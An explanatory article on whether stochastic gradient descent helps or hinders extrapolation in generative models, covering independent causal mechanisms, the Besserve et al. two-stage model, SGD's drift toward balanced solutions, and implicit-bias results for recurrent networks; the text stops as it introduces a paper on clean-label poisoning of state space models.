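# Does Stochastic Gradient Descent Preserve or Hinder Extrapolation in Generative Models?

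## What it means for a generative model to extrapolate

A generative model is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that produces new examples resembling its training data, such as faces after training on photographs of faces or sentences after training on text. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the field, describes the task in terms of probability. The training examples are samples from an unknown distribution. The network defines its own distribution through adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them to bring the two distributions as close together as possible. By this standard, a good model produces samples that match the data in appearance and in statistics.

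Three families of model come up repeatedly in the literature. A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which compresses each example to a short code, with a decoder, which rebuilds the example from the code. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple random distribution, so that the decoder can later generate new examples from codes drawn at random. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random noise into examples, against a discriminator, which classifies examples as real or generated. A diffusion model uses a fixed process that gradually adds noise to the data, and trains a network to reverse that process in small denoising steps. All three pass random input with a known distribution through many layers to produce data, and this shared structure is what matters for most of what follows.

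All of these models are trained by some version of gradient descent. A loss function measures the misfit between model and data, and each step moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Using the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample, called a minibatch. The random error from using only part of the data is called minibatch noise. Theorists often study gradient flow, a simpler version in which the steps are infinitely small and there is no noise.

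### Mechanisms and interventions

A model can match the data perfectly without producing them the way the world does. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gives the example of a table listing the altitude and average annual temperature of weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, so the natural description combines how altitudes are spread over the country with what temperature goes with a given altitude. But the table can also be described by how temperatures are spread and what altitude goes with a given temperature, and both descriptions reproduce it exactly.

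The distribution of altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, but the physics of how altitude affects temperature is nearly the same. A model that describes altitude, and then temperature given altitude, therefore needs only its altitude distribution replaced, whereas a model that describes temperature, and then altitude given temperature, needs both parts replaced.

A *mechanism* is one stage of the process that produces the data, and it can change while the other stages stay the same. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one mechanism. An *environment* is a setting in which data are collected while every mechanism stays fixed, so Austria and Switzerland are two environments. Formally, each variable is a function of its direct causes plus some independent noise, and an intervention replaces one of those functions and leaves the rest alone. *Causality in the human niche* (2025)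 gives the everyday example of turning on a hose, which wets the ground but does not change how rain wets it.

This rests on the *independence of mechanisms*, the principle that the stages of a causal process carry no information about one another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* explains that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one does not help in guessing another. The variables themselves can still be correlated. Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, for example, but a map of the Alps gives no information about the physics of air. The principle is an assumption that usually holds but sometimes fails, as when an object is seen from an accidental viewpoint where unrelated edges happen to line up, which can produce an optical illusion.

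*Extrapolation* here means correctly predicting the data that would appear after an intervention absent from training. In an older, geometric sense, the word means prediction outside the region that the training points enclose. *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments* (2021) argues that the geometric sense is insufficient for neural networks because they can transform their inputs almost arbitrarily. It instead frames extrapolation as predicting what the output would have been in environment B, given data from environment A. An ordinary statistical model cannot provide this prediction because it specifies only one distribution, whereas a causal model specifies one for each possible intervention.

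### The two-stage model

The claim that SGD can get in the way of extrapolation comes from Besserve, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*. They cut a generative network in two at some hidden layer and write it as

X = f₂(V) = f₂(f₁(Z)),

where Z is the random input, V = f₁(Z) is whatever the hidden layer holds, and X is the output. They then make two idealising assumptions. The real data come from a process of exactly this form, with a true pair (f₁\*, f₂\*) whose two members are real causal mechanisms. And training succeeds completely, so that the distribution of the model's output equals that of the data. Neither holds for a real network trained on photographs. The point of assuming them is to remove poor fit as an explanation: whatever goes wrong with extrapolation after that has some other cause.

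The paper's running example is a toy "eye generator". Z is a black image with a single lit pixel at a random place. Each stage is a convolution, which stamps a copy of a small pattern, the kernel, onto every lit pixel. The first kernel is two dots a fixed distance apart, so V is an image with two dots. The second kernel is a drawing of an eye, so X is an image with two eyes. The first kernel sets the distance between the eyes and the second sets their shape, and in the true model the two are unrelated.

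The intervention stretches the first kernel horizontally. This moves the dots apart, and the second stage draws the same eye at each new position. The result is a plausible face with wider-set eyes, as one would want from a model that had captured how the images are produced.

### Many pairs fit, few respond correctly

Training on the images, however, only constrains the final output. Besserve and colleagues call the set of all pairs (f₁, f₂) that reproduce the training distribution perfectly the *solution set*. If this set contains only the true pair, the model has *structural identifiability*. The data then determine the two mechanisms, and interventions on the model predict the effects of the same interventions in the world. *Identifiability* in general only requires that the data determine the true mechanisms up to harmless changes.

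Structural identifiability can fail in two ways. Two different overall functions from Z to X may happen to give the same distribution of outputs. Or there may be only one overall function, which splits into two stages in more than one way. Besserve and colleagues concentrate on the split, and it is easy to see why it is such a general problem. Take any invertible map ω on the hidden layer, apply its inverse at the end of the first stage, and undo that at the start of the second:

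f₂(ω(ω⁻¹(f₁(Z)))) = f₂(f₁(Z)).

The new first stage applies f₁ and then ω⁻¹, and the new second stage applies ω and then f₂. If the architecture can express both stages, the new pair is also in the solution set, and no amount of data of the same kind can distinguish it from the original pair.

Now intervene. Suppose the intervention applies a transformation g to the hidden layer. The true model gives f₂(g(f₁(Z))). The alternative gives

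f₂(ω(g(ω⁻¹(f₁(Z))))).

The map and its inverse are no longer adjacent. They still cancel if g and ω commute, but in general g and ω do not commute, and the two models produce different outputs.

Some choices of ω are harmless because they leave the model's output unchanged. Doubling every entry of the first kernel and halving every entry of the second is one example. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on and set negative ones to zero, have a similar *rescaling symmetry*. Shrinking a hidden unit's incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing weights by the same factor does not change the output. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) distinguishes harmless choices from harmful ones using a formula in which two parameters appear only as a product. The data cannot determine either parameter, but every setting with the right product gives the same model. Settings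 are a problem when they agree on the training data but give different models. The same work shows this in small networks fitted to a one-dimensional curve without noise. Networks that start from different initial weights reach the same fit inside the training region but tend to make different predictions outside it, for all three sizes of training region tested.

To compare responses to interventions rather than single outputs, Besserve and colleagues define a model's *extrapolated class* as the set of distributions obtained by applying each intervention from a chosen family to its first stage. For the eye generator, the family is all horizontal stretches, and the extrapolated class of the true model is a collection of eye generators with different distances between the eyes. The family must form a group, meaning that any two interventions combine into another in the family and each has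 an inverse that undoes it. This allows shifting a variable by a fixed amount but rules out forcing it to a fixed value, since no intervention can then recover its earlier value. The researcher chooses the family by judging which changes are plausible in the application.

Besserve and colleagues give a second kernel pair that fits the eye images just as well as the true one, but neither of its kernels has a clear role. Stretching the first kernel of this pair produces periodic interference patterns instead of a pair of eyes set further apart.

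The reason is clearest in terms of spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine ripples that add up to an image, because convolution simply multiplies the strengths of two kernels frequency by frequency. Write k₁(u) and k₂(u) for the strengths of the true kernels at frequency u. An alternative pair divides the first by some factor w(u) and multiplies the second by the same factor, so the product is unchanged. Stretching the first kernel by g moves its content along the frequency axis, and what now sits at u came from u/g. The output becomes

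k₂(u) · k₁(u/g) · w(u)/w(u/g).

The first two terms are the right answer, and the last is the error. The error equals 1 for every stretch only if w is the same at all frequencies, that is, if the alternative differs from the truth only in scale. Besserve and colleagues prove this for a one-dimensional version of the model. So for this family of interventions, getting the extrapolated class right is nearly as hard as finding the true kernels.

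In a simpler model of theirs, each stage multiplies each coordinate by a separate positive number. Suppose there are two coordinates, and the true first stage multiplies them by (1, 4) and the true second stage by (4, 4). Together the stages multiply by (4, 16). A model whose stages are both (2, 4) also multiplies by (4, 16), so the original data cannot distinguish it from the true model. But if an intervention swaps the two numbers in the first stage, the true model multiplies by (16, 4) and the alternative by (8, 8).

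In practice nobody has the true pair to compare with, so Besserve and colleagues use a proxy, the *generic ratio*. It divides the actual value of some property of the output by that property's average over random interventions on the first stage. If the two stages are unrelated, the actual value should be typical and the ratio should be 1. With the average squared output as the property (and inputs whose squares average 1), the true pair above gives 136 both before and after the swap, so its ratio is 1. The pair with (2, 4) in both stages gives 136 before and 64 after, an average of 100, so its ratio is 1.36. This alternative fits well because its two stages have large numbers in the same place, and that coincidence raises the ratio above 1.

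A ratio far from 1 is evidence of entangled stages, but a ratio of 1 does not show that the model extrapolates. For example, a model with (1, 1) in the first stage and (4, 16) in the second also fits the data and has a ratio of exactly 1, but swapping its first-stage numbers changes nothing.

### Fluorescent hair

Besserve and colleagues also give an example from a real network, a VAE trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which fluorescent hair is very rare or absent. Without labelling any hair or selecting photographs for the purpose, they identified the channels in the last hidden layer that control hair. They then edited the final convolution, which turns that layer into red, green and blue. According to the appendix in the extended version of the paper (2020), flipping the sign of the relevant weights made the hair pink, and also permuting the colour channels made it green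 or blue. The haircut kept its shape because the layers that set the shape were unchanged.

So a network trained in the ordinary way can have at least some usable separation between its stages. It is unclear how far this result generalises, because colour is an unusually easy case. The last layer of an image network feeds the colour channels directly, and Besserve and colleagues say that the example exploits features specific to how images encode colour, which is why most of their analysis uses stretching instead.

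### Three problems under one name

Research papers use "extrapolation" for at least three different situations, and evidence from one does not automatically carry over to another.

The eye generator and the hair example both involve changing a layer inside a model trained on unlabeled data from a single environment. The correct output after the change is what the world would produce if the corresponding real mechanism changed. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) starts from the same principle of independent mechanisms to look for isolated interventions inside language models.

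Asking for an unseen condition or combination is different because only the request is new and the network is unchanged. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation*, use the example of a peacock eating ice cream, where the training set contains peacocks and contains ice cream being eaten, but never both in one picture. If the two conditions affect separate features of the image, a model can learn each part from the pictures that have it and combine them. If they affect the same feature, as both do with the beak, the data generally don't determine the distribution of the new pictures. Zhang and colleagues show that a model can still construct individual valid pictures in this case, provided some form of the shared feature occurs under each condition separately. This is a weaker result than getting the whole distribution right, but it may be enough for someone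 who needs only one picture.

The remaining situation is training on several environments to predict a new one, as when a model trained on weather stations from several countries must handle stations in another. Comparing environments shows which parts of the process change and which stay fixed, information that a single environment lacks. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats environments, interventions and conditioning inputs as values of one "attribute", and studies when two models that agree at the observed values must also agree at the unseen ones. Fitting the observed data is not enough to guarantee this, because two models can match under every observed condition and still disagree elsewhere. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) studies a variant with one training distribution plus as little as a single example from outside its range, and notes that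 most work on changed test distributions keeps the test data within the range of the training data.

The argument about SGD concerns the changed layer. With one environment and no labels, the data do not distinguish between the pairs in the solution set, so the optimiser, the starting weights or the architecture has the most scope to determine which pair the model learns. Labels or extra environments can shrink the solution set before the optimiser has any effect.

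Researchers hold three main views on what determines which of the equally good fits a model learns. Besserve and colleagues argue that ordinary SGD can drift within the solution set towards pairs that extrapolate badly, so training should explicitly enforce independence of mechanisms. A second view is that gradient training often leads to the solutions that extrapolate, because SGD has a built-in bias towards some fits over others, which other researchers credit with helping supervised learning. A third view treats the optimiser as secondary. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and Nagler, 2026) argues that data from a single training window fit infinitely many processes that diverge outside it, and that the right choice among them has to come from the architecture, the pretraining, the form of the data or domain knowledge.

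## The view that SGD hinders extrapolation

Besserve and colleagues start from the smallest model in which two stages can compensate for each other. The first stage multiplies its input by a positive number b, and the second multiplies the result by a positive number a. The input is always 1, so the output is ab. The real process has the same form, with true values a\* and b\*, and produces c = a\*b\*. Every observation equals c plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. This imitates training the decoder of a VAE without the encoder that would supply its input.

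With unlimited data, fitting the model means minimising the loss

(c − ab)²,

which is zero wherever ab = c. Those points form a hyperbola, and the hyperbola is the solution set. If c = 1, it contains the pair a = 2, b = 0.5, the pair a = 1, b = 1, and infinitely many others. With only one number per stage, the choice between them is harmless because they differ only in scale. But a model with many coordinates has one such hyperbola for each coordinate, and there the choices can add up to different mechanisms. So it matters where on the hyperbola training ends.

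### Gradient flow keeps its starting imbalance

The slope of the loss is −2b(c − ab) in the direction of a and −2a(c − ab) in the direction of b. Gradient flow moves each number against its slope:

da/dt = 2b(c − ab)

db/dt = 2a(c − ab)

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes the right-hand sides identical. So a² and b² change at the same rate, and their difference a² − b², the *imbalance*, stays constant. Gradient flow therefore ends at the one point on the hyperbola that has the same imbalance as the starting weights.

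But gradient flow reaches the true pair only if the starting weights happen to have the true imbalance, and the data contain no information about that imbalance. Gradient flow can also end up close to where SGD does. If c = 1 and the weights start at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the imbalance is −0.03, and gradient flow stops at about a = 0.99 and b = 1.01, which is almost balanced even though there was no noise. Small starting weights always have a small imbalance, whatever the true imbalance is. The argument against SGD therefore matters most for runs that start at, or pass through, an unbalanced solution worth keeping.

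### SGD wears the imbalance away

SGD uses one noisy observation c_n at a time. Write e = c_n − ab for the model's error on that observation, and r for the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. One step replaces a by a + 2rbe and b by b + 2rae. It therefore multiplies the sum a + b by 1 + 2re and the difference a − b by 1 − 2re. The imbalance is the sum times the difference, so the step multiplies it by

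(1 + 2re)(1 − 2re) = 1 − 4r²(c_n − ab)².

The sign of the error has dropped out, so errors in either direction shrink the imbalance. Only an enormous step (r times the error above about 0.7) could enlarge it. The noise therefore steadily reduces the imbalance rather than making it wander at random. Meanwhile, minimizing the loss keeps ab close to c. The result is *drift*, a slow movement along the solution set while the fit stays the same. It leads to the *balanced solution*, where a = b = √c.

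Besserve and colleagues prove a version of this for averages. If the initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian around a point of the solution set, one SGD step multiplies the expected imbalance by a factor between 0 and 1. In their simulation, the weights first reach the hyperbola and then move along it until they are close to (√c, √c).

Gradient flow has no such drift because the factor contains r squared. With a learning rate ten times smaller, each step removes a hundredth as much of the imbalance, but covering the same stretch of training takes only ten times as many steps, so the total effect is a tenth as large. As the learning rate approaches zero, so does the total effect.

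Near the solution set, the squared error averages about σ², so by the same formula each step multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 4r²σ². With r = 0.01 and σ = 1, the factor is 0.9996 and the imbalance halves in about 1,700 steps. A model that starts at a = 2 and b = 0.5 would by then be at about a = 1.52 and b = 0.66. With σ = 0.1, halving the imbalance takes about 170,000 steps.

Averaging over a minibatch has the same effect as reducing σ. A batch of 100 observations cuts the noise's standard deviation to a tenth, so with σ = 1 the imbalance again takes about 170,000 steps to halve. Whether drift matters in a given run depends heavily on such settings. Drift also continues only while the errors persist. If every observation were exactly c, the error would vanish once the model fitted the data, and the imbalance would stop shrinking.

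The formula holds whatever the source of the error, so errors other than minibatch noise can also balance the weights. Gradient descent on the full dataset also takes finite steps, but its errors normally die out before they have removed much of the imbalance. At a very large learning rate, the weights keep overshooting instead. In *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran noise-free gradient descent on two vectors of ten numbers, which started with lengths 18 and 0.09 and had a target product of 1. The distance between the vectors fell from about 18 to about 0.015.

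Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, finds that in the two-number model, large steps reduce the imbalance through oscillation, while at smaller learning rates persistent noise in the targets makes the balanced solution attracting. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a much more general result for any loss with a rescaling symmetry. The drift toward balance is therefore well established, at least in theory, but its effect on extrapolation is harder to determine.

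Other accounts of SGD would also favour the balanced solution. It has the smallest a² + b² of any point on the hyperbola, so it is the minimum-norm solution. Wang and colleagues show that a² + b² also measures the sharpness of the loss at a solution in this kind of model, so the balanced solution is the flattest. They describe a common belief that flat solutions generalise better. But flatness here depends only on how close a and b are in magnitude, which is unrelated to which pair is true.

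### Other optimisers end elsewhere

The drift towards balance depends on details of the algorithm. Besserve and colleagues try an asynchronous variant that updates a first and then uses the new a to compute the update for b, as can happen when computation runs in parallel. The loss, data and solution set are unchanged, but in their simulation the weights now drift towards an axis, with one shrinking towards zero while the other grows. This happens because the changed order adds another term in r² to the change in the imbalance. That term does not vanish when a = b, so the weights no longer stay at the balanced solution.

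*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) studies a simplified version of Adam, a very common optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In the simplified version, every weight moves by the same fixed amount and only the sign of the gradient matters. For a pair of single numbers, a and b, the continuous form of this method conserves |a| − |b| instead of a² − b². Noise does not change this while a and b are both positive, because their gradients always have the same sign, so any observation moves both numbers up or both down by the same amount. Their difference stays constant, and there is no drift towards balance.

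This holds only roughly for full Adam, because it averages over past gradients. Besserve and colleagues used Adam to train their face generators, so the derivation for SGD does not directly explain what happened in those networks.

### From two numbers to two mechanisms

To get from imbalance to extrapolation, Besserve and colleagues use their model with a separate multiplier for each coordinate, which is just many copies of the two-number model side by side. In this *diagonal model*

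X = ABZ,

the matrices A and B have positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so coordinate k of the output is a_k b_k Z_k. The numbers b_k make up the first stage and the numbers a_k the second. The inputs Z_k are positive and independent, and their squares average 1.

The model has d − 1 coordinates, where d is a prime number, and an intervention g replaces b_k by b_(gk mod d). This stands in for stretching a kernel, which moves its content along the frequency axis. Because d is prime, each g shuffles the coordinates, and as g runs from 1 to d − 1, each entry of b occupies every position exactly once.

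Suppose a pair (a, b) gives the right products. As with the kernels of the eye generator, it also responds correctly to these interventions only if it differs from the true pair (a\*, b\*) just in scale, meaning that a is a\* multiplied by some number and b is b\* divided by the same number. Besserve and colleagues prove this by averaging over all interventions. The average factor applied to coordinate k is a_k · mean(b). If the model and the truth have the same extrapolated class, their averages are equal, so a_k · mean(b) = a\*_k · mean(b\*) for every k. Hence a is proportional to a\*, and since the products are fixed, b is proportional to b\*.

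With the input again fixed at 1, SGD treats each coordinate separately, and each drifts to its own balanced point, a_k = b_k = √c_k, where c_k = a\*_k b\*_k is the true product. By the result above, this solution extrapolates correctly exactly when √c_k is proportional to a\*_k, which means that the two true stages, a\* and b\*, are proportional to each other. Except in the trivial case where neither stage varies, this is the opposite of what independence of mechanisms would lead one to expect.

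### Measuring the dependence

The generic ratio detects this failure without access to the true pair. Besserve and colleagues apply it to the power of the output, which here is the mean of a_k² b_k². Since each b visits each position equally often, the average power over all interventions is just the mean of a² times the mean of b², and the ratio becomes

ρ = mean(a²b²) / (mean(a²) · mean(b²)).

A ratio of this form first appeared in work on telling causes from effects. Shajarisales, Janzing and colleagues (2015), in *Telling cause from effect in deterministic linear dynamical systems*, looked at pairs of time series in which one drives the other through a linear filter. They assumed that the filter does not systematically amplify the frequencies that happen to be strong in its input. They also rewrote the ratio in a form that makes its meaning clearer, which for the diagonal model becomes

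ρ = 1 + covariance(a², b²) / (mean(a²) · mean(b²)).

So a ratio of 1 simply means that the squared numbers in the two stages are uncorrelated.

There is some reason to expect real mechanisms to have a ratio near 1. Shajarisales and colleagues prove that a filter with many coefficients, picked at random from all filters of the same length and energy, has a ratio close to 1 with high probability. A short filter's ratio can be far from 1 by chance.

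Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues (2017), in *Group invariance principles for causal generative models*, generalised the idea from filters to any group of random transformations. Their example is a picture of a red triangle partly covering a yellow square, in which all the edges lie on seven straight lines. If the triangle is in front, turning the square by a random angle still leaves seven lines. But the same picture could come from a notched yellow shape lying on top of a red one. In that case, turning one shape almost always adds at least two lines, so the original seven would have been a suspicious coincidence. They expect the equality to hold only approximately in practice, so a ratio slightly different from 1 is not evidence against a model.

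The balanced solution fails this test in a predictable way. With a = b = √c, the ratio becomes

ρ = mean(c²) / mean(c)²,

which is 1 plus the variance of c divided by its squared mean. It can never be below 1, and it equals 1 only if all the products are the same. Besserve and colleagues state this for large models. If the true numbers in each stage are independent draws from two distributions that are not constant, then as the number of coordinates grows, the ratio of the balanced solution tends to E[c²]/E[c]², which is greater than 1. (E denotes the expected value.) The size of the violation therefore depends on how much the products vary. If they are all nearly equal, the ratio stays close to 1.

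### A worked example

A small example, which does not come from the paper, shows the whole argument in numbers. Take d = 5, so there are four coordinates, and let the truth be

a = (1, 2, 1, 2) and b = (1, 1, 2, 2).

The products are (1, 2, 2, 4). Each pairing of a small or large a with a small or large b occurs once, so the stages are uncorrelated. The means of a² and b² are both 2.5, and the mean of a²b² is their product, 6.25, so the ratio is 1.

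SGD's balanced solution has values of about (1, 1.41, 1.41, 2) in both stages. It gives the same products, but its ratio is 6.25/5.06, or about 1.23.

The intervention g = 2 moves b₂ to position 1, b₄ to position 2, b₁ to position 3 (because 2 × 3 = 6 leaves remainder 1), and b₃ to position 4. The true first stage becomes (1, 2, 1, 2), and the true products become (1, 4, 1, 4). In the balanced solution, the first stage becomes (1.41, 2, 1, 1.41) and the products are about (1.41, 2.83, 1.41, 2.83). The model correctly makes coordinates 2 and 4 larger than the others, but only by a factor of 2 instead of 4.

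The table gives the products under all four values of g, where g = 1 changes nothing. The last column shows a third model, which has the two true stages in the wrong order, with (1, 1, 2, 2) for a and (1, 2, 1, 2) for b.

| Intervention | Truth | Balanced solution | Stages swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 4 |
| g = 2 | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 1.41, 2.83, 1.41, 2.83 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
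| g = 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.41, 1.41, 2.83, 2.83 | 1, 1, 4, 4 |
| g = 4 | 2, 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 4, 2 |

The swapped model fits the data perfectly and has a ratio of exactly 1, because exchanging a and b does not change the formula. But under g = 2 it gives (2, 2, 2, 2) instead of the correct (1, 4, 1, 4). It does worse than the balanced solution under every intervention that changes anything. Its squared errors over the three interventions total 38, compared with about 10 for the balanced solution.

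Each entry in the balanced column is the geometric mean of the entries on either side of it (the square root of their product). For example, 2.83 is the square root of 4 × 2. The same holds for any true pair and any intervention of this kind, because the balanced model's factor at coordinate k is √(a_k b_k · a_gk b_gk), which is the square root of the product of the true response, a_k b_gk, and the swapped response, b_k a_gk. So SGD lands exactly halfway, on a multiplicative scale, between the correct assignment of the two mechanisms and the reversed one. That is arguably a sensible compromise if nothing in the data or the architecture indicates which stage does what, but it is exactly right only when the two responses coincide.

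A ratio of 1 is therefore not sufficient for correct extrapolation, but it is necessary when the true stages are uncorrelated. Rescaling the stages leaves the ratio unchanged, so any model that extrapolates correctly has the same ratio as the true process. If the true stages are correlated, that ratio is not 1, and a model with a ratio of 1 is wrong. Besserve and colleagues ensure that the true ratio is 1 by assuming that the chosen property stays constant across the whole extrapolated class. The example meets a weaker condition. The power of the true output varies across the four interventions (6.25, 8.5, 4 and 6.25), but it averages 6.25 and the ratio is still 1.

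The example also shows how quickly drift could spoil a good solution. Suppose SGD starts at the true pair, whose imbalances are (0, 3, −3, 0), with r = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. After about 1,700 steps, the imbalances have halved and the ratio has risen from 1 to about 1.16. After another 1,700, the ratio is about 1.22, nearly at its final value.

### The convolutional model

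The eye generator uses kernels instead of lists of numbers, but the two cases are almost the same after a Fourier transform, because the kernels' strengths multiply at each frequency. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of squared errors over pixels equals, up to a constant, the sum of squared errors over frequencies. Besserve and colleagues fix the lit pixel at one location, and the training problem then splits into a separate two-number problem for each frequency, with k₁(u) and k₂(u) in the roles of b and a.

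These strengths are complex numbers, because a ripple has a position as well as a height, but the algebra is the same. One SGD step multiplies |k₁(u)|² − |k₂(u)|² by 1 − 4r²|e|², where e is now the error at frequency u. So the drift makes the two kernels equally strong at every frequency. Besserve and colleagues don't prove a separate theorem for this case, but they simulate SGD on the eye generator and find that the strengths move towards equality in the same way.

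For convolutions, the generic ratio becomes the *spectral density ratio*:

ρ = mean(|k₁|²|k₂|²) / (mean(|k₁|²) · mean(|k₂|²)),

where the means run over all frequencies except zero. Frequency zero is the overall brightness of the kernel, which stretching cannot move. The true eye generator has a ratio of 1, and the reason is intuitive: moving the eyes apart does not change the total power of the image, as long as the eyes do not overlap. In the balanced solution, each kernel has the square root of the strengths in the finished image. Its ratio is then greater than 1, unless the image happens to be equally strong at all frequencies.

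The true model keeps the spacing and the shape of the eyes in separate kernels, but in the balanced model each kernel mixes the two equally, as a geometric mean. Stretching the first balanced kernel therefore gives an image whose frequency strengths are halfway between those of two other images. One is the correct image, with normal eyes set further apart, and the other has stretched eyes at the normal distance. The result contains traces of both spacings and both shapes, which is consistent with the interference patterns that Besserve and colleagues report for a wrong pair of kernels.

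They also ran 200 simulations with different random seeds and d = 5. Each run began with the true kernels, scaled to a total energy of 1, plus random noise between 0 and 1, and used a learning rate of 0.01. With ordinary SGD, the spectral density ratio eventually drifted far above 1, as the theory predicts. A penalty that enforces independence prevented this. The simulations are less clear evidence that SGD ruins a good solution, because the noise was large compared with kernels whose total energy is 1, so the runs probably began some distance from the true kernels.

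This argument is harder to extend to practical networks, because the frequency-by-frequency drift requires that nothing sit between the two convolutions. In the linear model, any change in the first kernel's strength at one frequency can be undone by changing the second kernel at the same frequency, so the drift has a separate direction to act on at every frequency. A ReLU between the layers removes most of that freedom. *Transformative or Conservative?* proves that in a convolutional network with one hidden ReLU layer, gradient flow generally conserves only one independent quantity per hidden channel, which is the total squared size of the kernels leading out of the channel minus that of the kernels leading in.

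If SGD evens out only that quantity, it changes the overall scale of the kernels but not their shapes, and changing the scale does not harm extrapolation. Noise could still move the weights of such a network in other ways, but the two-number calculation would not predict the direction.

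## The view that gradient training favours solutions that extrapolate

When many parameter settings fit the training data, gradient descent reaches some of them much more readily than others, even though no term in the loss favours them. Researchers call this *implicit bias*. The drift to the balanced solution is a harmful case, but most researchers study implicit bias because it usually seems to help.

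The clearest proofs that gradient training can help extrapolation concern recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and keep a running internal state. These networks predict sequences rather than generate images. Extrapolation here means that a network trained on short sequences also works on longer ones, so no mechanism changes. But as in the diagonal model, many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and the data alone do not determine which one the network learns.

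### Recurrent networks on longer sequences

Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, study a linear network whose state s is a list of d numbers:

s_t = A s_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C s_t

The matrix A carries the state forward, B feeds in the input x, and C reads off the output y. If the input is a 1 followed by zeros, the outputs are

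CB, CAB, CA²B, CA³B, …

This list is the *impulse response*. It determines everything the network does, because every output is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by the entry for its age. Training on sequences of length k constrains only the first k entries. To extrapolate, the network must also get all the later entries right.

The training data come from a "teacher" network with no memory, which multiplies the latest input by a positive number w\*. The correct impulse response is therefore w\*, 0, 0, and so on. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues assume unlimited training sequences with uncorrelated inputs, so the loss depends only on the squared errors in the first k entries.

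If the training sequence length k is greater than the state dimension d, every perfect fit to the training data extrapolates, but otherwise some do not. In one counterexample, A moves the d numbers of the state one place around a ring at each step, while B writes to the first place and C reads from it. The network correctly outputs each input when it arrives, but wrongly outputs it again d steps later, when it has travelled around the ring. Training sequences no longer than d end before this error appears.

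Gradient descent avoids such solutions if the initial weights are symmetric, meaning that A equals its own transpose and C is the transpose of B. For d ≥ k > 2, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that if gradient descent then converges to zero loss, the solution extrapolates. The first step of the proof is that B and C have mirror-image roles in the loss, so every update preserves the symmetry. The second step uses the fact that a rotation turns a symmetric A into a diagonal matrix with entries λ_i. If the rotated B has entries u_i, the impulse response becomes

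CA^jB = Σ u_i² λ_i^j.

When the loss is zero, CA²B is also zero. It is a sum of terms u_i² λ_i², none of which can be negative, so each term must be zero. Then for each i, either u_i or λ_i is zero, so all the later entries are zero too.

The result requires an exact fit, because the same paper constructs symmetric networks with arbitrarily small loss whose errors grow without limit on longer sequences. In practice, however, the result seems to hold well beyond its assumptions. The experiments used networks with d = 30, ordinary random initial weights, the Adam optimiser and training sequences of length 5. Linear networks and two common nonlinear types (LSTMs and GRUs) all extrapolated to length 15. When the researchers added wrong targets for the later steps, the same networks still fitted the short sequences but failed on the longer ones, so it was possible to fit the short sequences without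 extrapolating.

A memoryless teacher is a very easy case. *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues, 2022) allows a teacher with memory, whose state contains d̂ numbers. The network being trained, called the student, has a much larger state of d numbers. The theorem assumes that d > k > 2d̂, that the matrices A are symmetric, and that the teacher and the student's initial weights are both balanced (C is the transpose of B). Under these conditions, if gradient flow reaches zero loss, the student extrapolates to sequences of any length, however large d is.

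The proof rescales the weights u_i² into probabilities, which is possible because they cannot be negative in a balanced network. Entry j of the impulse response is then the j-th moment (the average of λ^j) of a random variable that takes the values λ_i with these probabilities. The teacher's variable takes at most d̂ values. By a known theorem, its first 2d̂ moments distinguish it from every other such variable, even those that take many more values. So a student that matches the teacher on more than 2d̂ entries matches it on all of them.

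With d̂ = 1, the argument only requires computing a variance. Suppose the teacher's impulse response is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. If a balanced student matches the first three entries, its random variable has mean 0.5 and mean square 0.25. The variance is therefore zero, so the variable always equals 0.5 and the student matches all later entries too. An unbalanced student can also have negative weights. For example, the values 0, 1 and −1 with weights 0.75, 0.375 and −0.125 give 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which is wrong from the fourth entry onwards.

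Balance also arises by itself when the initial weights are small. While the weights are close to zero, the sum of B and the transpose of C grows exponentially, and their difference shrinks at the same rate. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that, for d above 20, random weights close enough to zero become almost balanced with probability at least 0.75. This process doesn't require noise, unlike the drift in the two-number model.

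In their experiments with d̂ = 5 and d = 40, the extrapolation error was low when training sequences were longer than 2d̂ = 10 and high when they were shorter, as the theorem predicts. The threshold stayed at 2d̂ in a test with Adam, ordinary initial weights and a teacher that was neither symmetric nor balanced. GRUs also had a threshold, but at about four times the size of the teacher's state, which the theory does not explain.

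### One correct example can undo the benefit

These theorems assume unlimited data. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned With Clean Labels*, study training on a finite set of examples. A structured state space model is a linear recurrent network whose matrix A has a restricted form, here diagonal. Some large language models use these models as components.

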